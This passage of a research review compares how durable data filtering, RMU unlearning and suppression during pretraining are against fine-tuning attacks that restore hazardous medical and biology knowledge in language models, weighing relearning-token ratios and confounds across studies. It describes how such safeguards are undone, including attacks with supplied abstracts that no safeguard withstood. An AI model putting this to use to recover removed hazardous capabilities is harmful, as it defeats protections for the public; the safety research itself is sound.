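Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed papers until each matched the medical loss of the unfiltered baseline. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed fewer tokens than any filtered model. The last column of the table gives the savings calculated with each filtered model in turn as the never-exposed model.

| Filtered model | Tokens needed, as a multiple of RMU | Savings of the RMU model |
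|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 | 0.67 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 | 0.92 |

In their introduction, Rathi and Radford describe filtering as ten times more robust than unlearning. That figure fits token removal, but the ratio is only 1.5 for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used.

The savings range from a third to over nine-tenths, even though every row uses the same unlearned model. None of the filtered models is a fully adequate substitute for a model that was never exposed to the hazardous knowledge.

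The difference between the two kinds of token filtering, loss masking and removal, is probably the study's best evidence about the effect of exposure itself. Both use the same classifier, and neither trains the model to predict the flagged words, but loss masking leaves them in the model's input. The model trained with removal needed about 4.3 times (13/3) as many tokens to relearn as the loss-masked model did. Exposure to medical words during pretraining, even without training to predict them, apparently makes medicine much easier to learn later. Part of the difference may have other causes. Removal breaks up sentences, which may then teach less biology, and any token that occurs only in medical words would be new to the model trained with removal.

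One weakness of the comparison with RMU is the choice of retain set. Rathi and Radford used PubMed papers as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old literature, as the retain set. The retain term therefore protected the model's activations on novels but not on biology. Since biology papers resemble medical papers much more than novels do, RMU probably scrambled the activations on both kinds of papers.

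This choice could bias the result in either direction, though nobody has tested either possibility. If the damage to biology slowed the relearning of medicine, RMU looks more durable than it is, and the true advantage of filtering is larger than 1.5. But a retain set of novels also lets RMU satisfy its objective by scrambling anything that reads like a scientific paper, and a few steps of training on papers might reverse such a crude change. If the retain set had included biology papers, RMU would have had to separate medicine from biology, and the result might have been harder to undo.

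The RMU settings may also explain part of the trend with model size. Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost ground to filtering as models grew, but they used the same learning rate and constants at every size. The constant $c$ sets the length of the random vector that RMU pushes activations towards. If each activation stays about the same size while the network gets wider, the length of the whole activation vector grows with the square root of the width. From their smallest model to their largest, that is a factor of

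$$\sqrt{\frac{2048}{448}} \approx 2.1 .$$

The random vector would then be less than half as long relative to the activations in the largest model, so RMU may have been weaker there. Glarou and Jaggi scaled this constant to the activations and tuned RMU separately at each size. The best weight on the retain term fell from 125 in their smallest model to 1 in their largest. Their RMU models did not perform worse relative to filtering as size increased, although these models had less medical knowledge to recover because they started from a filtered corpus.

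Finally, Rathi and Radford chose the attack's learning rate by how quickly it restored the baseline's loss, but their appendix lists one rate per model size, not one per safeguard. If the safeguards shared a rate, it may have suited one of them better. Together, these weaknesses could plausibly explain a ratio of 1.5, but they are much less likely to explain the 13-fold ratio between token removal and RMU.

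### Why RMU loses in one study and wins in another

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, RMU models took longer to relearn medicine than filtered models did. The table shows results for their largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. Losses are relative to an unfiltered model. General loss is measured on running text, and biology and medical losses are measured on exam answers.

| Safeguard | General loss | Biology loss | Medical loss | Tokens to baseline PubMed loss | Relative to filtering |
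|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.00× |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47× |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36× |

At the three smaller sizes, the RMU models needed 1.34, 1.43 and 1.40 times as many tokens to relearn as the filtered ones. In the other study, however, an RMU model needed a third fewer tokens than a document-filtered one.

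The two studies applied RMU to different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so they measured $T_{FU}/T_F$. Rathi and Radford don't name their starting model, but they treat RMU as an alternative to filtering, which implies that they applied it to the unfiltered baseline and measured $T_F/T_U$. Both ratios can be above 1, because

$$T_U < T_F < T_{FU}$$

is a perfectly consistent ordering. A model that has learned medicine and then had it suppressed relearns fastest. A filtered model takes longer, and suppressing what little medicine it knows adds a further delay.

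If the two results applied to the same models, multiplying them would give the effect of filtering with RMU held constant:

$$\frac{T_{FU}}{T_U} = \frac{T_{FU}}{T_F} \times \frac{T_F}{T_U} \approx 1.47 \times 1.5 \approx 2.2 .$$

This is only a rough guide because the models differ in size and in the details of RMU, but it shows that the studies' results could be consistent with a modest benefit from document filtering.

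The setups are otherwise unusually similar. Glarou and Jaggi took their architecture, their pretraining corpus and most of the attack from Rathi and Radford. They used a different optimizer for their main models, but this doesn't explain the reversal. When they switched to AdamW, which Rathi and Radford used, RMU still increased the relearning time, from 0.27 to 0.32 million tokens for the 113-million-parameter model and from 0.19 to 0.29 million tokens for the 224-million-parameter model.

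Rathi and Radford also gave RMU much more data than the other study did. They matched the amount of medical text that their suppression method used during pretraining, roughly 400 million tokens for the largest model if suppression steps were as large as ordinary ones. The other study's 1,000 RMU steps covered about 8 million tokens, assuming its batch size of 8,192 is also in tokens. More unlearning could have made RMU more durable, although they trained well past the point where the loss on medical text stopped rising quickly.

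The reversal is also small in absolute terms. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.15 million tokens is little more than one step. Almost any correction that fine-tuning has to make before it can teach the model medicine, such as restoring the probabilities of common words, would take that many tokens. The extra 40% is therefore poor evidence that RMU removed anything.

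Glarou and Jaggi report that gradient ascent and circuit breaking, applied to filtered models at matched general loss, added even less resistance to fine-tuning than RMU did. This agrees with the slight effect of circuit breaking on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, although the two studies differ in subject and attack length.

### Slow relearning without less exposure

The suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered model to relearn the hazardous knowledge. Loss of biology knowledge cannot explain this difference, because the token-filtered model had lost more of it, as measured by exam answers. Lack of exposure to medical text cannot explain it either, because the suppressed model had been exposed to such text.

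Every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that raised the model's loss on documents from the most medical twentieth of the corpus. The filtered model never processed those documents. By a simple count of tokens, the suppressed model had more exposure to medicine and still took 20 times as long to relearn it. With the filtered model as a stand-in for a never-exposed one, its savings are

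$$S = 1 - 20.36 \approx -19.4 .$$

Savings this far below zero must mean that suppression made medicine harder to learn than it is for a model never trained on it, since the suppressed model can't have less medical knowledge than that one.

The comparison between suppression and RMU supports the same conclusion with exposure held roughly constant. Both methods started from the same filtered corpus and used the same number of tokens from the same medical documents. The RMU model had lost more biology knowledge and more general ability, which should have slowed its relearning, yet it reached the threshold with nearly 14 times fewer tokens than the suppression model. Two models with similar exposure to the target domain can therefore differ this much in durability, so a large durability ratio is weaker evidence of a difference in stored knowledge.

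The timing of suppression seems to be crucial. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents as suppression during pretraining. This added about 6% to the relearning time, whereas suppression during pretraining increased it 13.5-fold. General loss rose by almost the same amount in the two models, 0.05 and 0.04. The objectives were not identical, because the one for the finished model replaced ordinary pretraining steps with an extra term to preserve its predictions on general text.

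They also varied the starting point of suppression while keeping the number of suppression steps fixed. Two of their 224-million-parameter models are close to a capability-matched pair.

| Start of suppression | General loss | Biology loss | Relearning time relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of pretraining | +0.03 | +0.73 | 4.07× |
| After 20% of pretraining | +0.03 | +0.72 | 6.11× |

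These models had the same architecture, the same filtered corpus and almost identical losses on benign material, yet their relearning times differed by half. The result may be partly chance, because each model comes from a single pretraining run and the same change made almost no difference at 113 million parameters (3.05× and 3.01×). But it suggests that matching benign capability does not remove every influence on relearning speed, which may also depend on how a model came to lack knowledge of a subject.

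### The studies side by side

The table lists the main mismatch in each comparison and the direction in which it probably biases the result. It includes Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment and Lee and colleagues' distillation experiment.

| Study | Result | What was matched | Main mismatch and its likely direction | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering resists 10,000 steps; circuit breaking resists far fewer | Architecture, training tokens, attack | Less harmless biology in filtered models, which favours filtering; one learning rate, direction unknown | A large practical advantage for filtering, of uncertain size |
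| Rathi and Radford, 61 million to 1.8 billion | Filtering needs 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Architecture, size, attack text | RMU constants fixed across sizes, which may favour filtering; novels as retain text, direction unknown | The advantage of token removal, but perhaps not that of document filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 113 million to 1.03 billion | RMU adds 34% to 47% to filtering; suppression multiplies it by 3 to 20 | Architecture, training tokens, approximate general loss | At the largest size, more lost biology after RMU and token filtering, which works against suppression | Suppression's advantage on PubMed loss |
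| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | RMU takes 50 steps; two filters take 325 and 350 | Architecture, training steps | Less adjacent science after the strict filter, which favours filtering slightly | Most of the gap between filtering and RMU |
| Lee and colleagues, 100 and 300 million | A student with exposed weights relearns faster than one with random weights | Architecture, outputs, attack | More total training behind the exposed weights, which favours a finding of latent knowledge | A hidden advantage in the weights, with its source not fully identified |

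Researchers have demonstrated some of the distortions discussed here by changing the suspected cause and seeing the result change. Glarou and Jaggi showed that the choice of test matters, since models with equal PubMed loss differed widely on medical questions. They also found that changing the optimizer doubled the relearning time of their smallest filtered model. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with severe general damage regained almost nothing.

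Only Shilov and colleagues varied how much adjacent science was missing between filtered models, and the difference was too small to be sure of. Missing adjacent science may plausibly have distorted the other studies' results, particularly those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter removed large amounts of harmless biology. The effects of the learning rate in that study, the constants and retain text that Rathi and Radford used for RMU, and the extra training in Lee and colleagues' experiment are also untested. None of these studies shows that correcting for benign capability would reverse the ranking of filtering and unlearning.

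### Durability without a matched control

Researchers who report durability can answer much of this criticism by saying that they measured what an attacker would face, which requires no matched control. This defence is sound if they limit their claim to the models and attack they tested and the threshold they chose.

Counting the whole relearning delay as protection is harder to justify if the scarce resource is hazardous text rather than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. General biology text, however, is plentiful. If part of the delay comes from missing general biology, harmless text could supply that knowledge, and the model would need less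 hazardous text.

In the invented example used earlier, a filtered model needs 90 million target-domain tokens to relearn the hazardous knowledge, but only 45 million once its general biology knowledge is restored. Both figures describe the same released model, and the smaller one is the better estimate of protection when target text is scarce. In that case, claims about practical protection and claims about stored knowledge both depend on measuring relearning after benign biology training. O'Brien and colleagues mixed Wikipedia text into their attack and found no improvement, but Wikipedia covers every subject, so their test is weak evidence about the effect of training on biology.

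A long relearning time also offers less protection when an attacker doesn't need the model to relearn most of the material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard or combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test with the abstract provided.
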